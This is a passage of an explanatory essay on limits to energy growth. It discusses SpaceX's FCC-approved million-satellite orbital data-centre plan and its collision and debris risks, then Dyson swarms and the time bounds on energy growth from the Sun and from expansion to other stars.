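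SpaceX's plan is much larger. *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice from the FCC, the American communications regulator, describes a request for up to a million satellites between 500 and 2,000 km up. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026 but limited the satellites' altitude to 1,002 km. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* gives an average of 175 kW per satellite, so a million would supply 0.175 TW of computing, about three times what the world's data centres draw now. Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* gives 120 kW for the first design, which would bring the total to 0.12 TW.

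SpaceX asked the FCC to exempt it from deployment deadlines, but the FCC is requiring it to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). Elon Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027.

The approval is also conditional, because SpaceX must submit a final debris plan before it puts any satellites above 600 km. Every orbit in the sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) is higher than that. Half the satellites in that layout follow orbits tilted about 30 degrees from the equator. They would spend around a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, where they would need batteries or have to pause.

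SpaceX's satellites could collide, because satellites' paths cross and they move at over 7 km per second. In some of the planned rings, satellites would follow one another about 4 km apart, or half a second at that speed. A collision could scatter fragments that hit other satellites and create more fragments. In response to concerns about crowding, SpaceX calculates that its satellites' paths would fill only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km, but volume is a poor measure of the danger because it doesn't account for speed or crossing paths. In April 2026, the US Government Accountability Office named collisions and heat as significant challenges.

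Old satellites must also be disposed of. If the full system weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, and its satellites lasted five years and burned up on re-entry, about 350,000 tonnes would enter the atmosphere each year, over 20 times the mass of incoming meteoroids. SpaceX says it will expand in phases and monitor the effects.

Christopher Limbach, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Urbain that cost is a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility. Krishna Muralidharan, an engineer at the University of Arizona who works on orbital data centres, expected them to become commercially viable in about a decade. SpaceX itself has warned that they may never become viable, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX wins government approval to launch space data centres*.

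### The Sun's whole output

Much more energy is available farther from the Earth. The Earth intercepts 174,000 TW of sunlight, about one part in 2.2 billion of what the Sun emits. Collecting the rest would take a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed this in 1960, and engineers now call it a Dyson swarm. In its application, SpaceX describes its satellites as a first step towards a civilisation that uses the full power of its star.

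A swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need 2.8 × 10²³ square metres of collectors. Even if they weighed only 100 grams per square metre, like Binder's plastic film, their total mass would be 38% of the Moon's, not counting the computers. Signals from the far side of the Sun would take over 16 minutes to reach the Earth, so computers there would suit long research projects better than conversation.

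The times below apply the method used earlier for the waste-heat limit, starting from 20 TW.

| Energy source | Power | Doublings from today | Growth of 2.1% a year | Growth of 15% a year | Doubling every 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 TW | 13 | 430 years | 60 years | 29 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ TW | 44 | 1,460 years | 204 years | 97 years |

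If collectors turned only a fifth of the light into electricity, energy use would reach each limit about two doublings sooner. Waste heat would warm the Earth by 2°C after six doublings, so an economy could keep growing only by moving most of its energy use off the planet long before it ran out of sunlight.

After the Sun, the next doubling would need a second star like it. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long growth could continue if a civilisation spread outwards in a sphere. The number of stars in the sphere rises with the cube of its radius $X$, so for energy use to grow at a rate $r$, the edge must move outwards at $rX/3$. That speed reaches the speed of light, $c$, when

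$$X = \frac{3c}{r}$$

If energy use grows 15% a year, this happens when the edge is 20 light-years away, about 33 years after the civilisation has used up the Sun's output. After that, energy use could grow no faster than the cube of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall every year.
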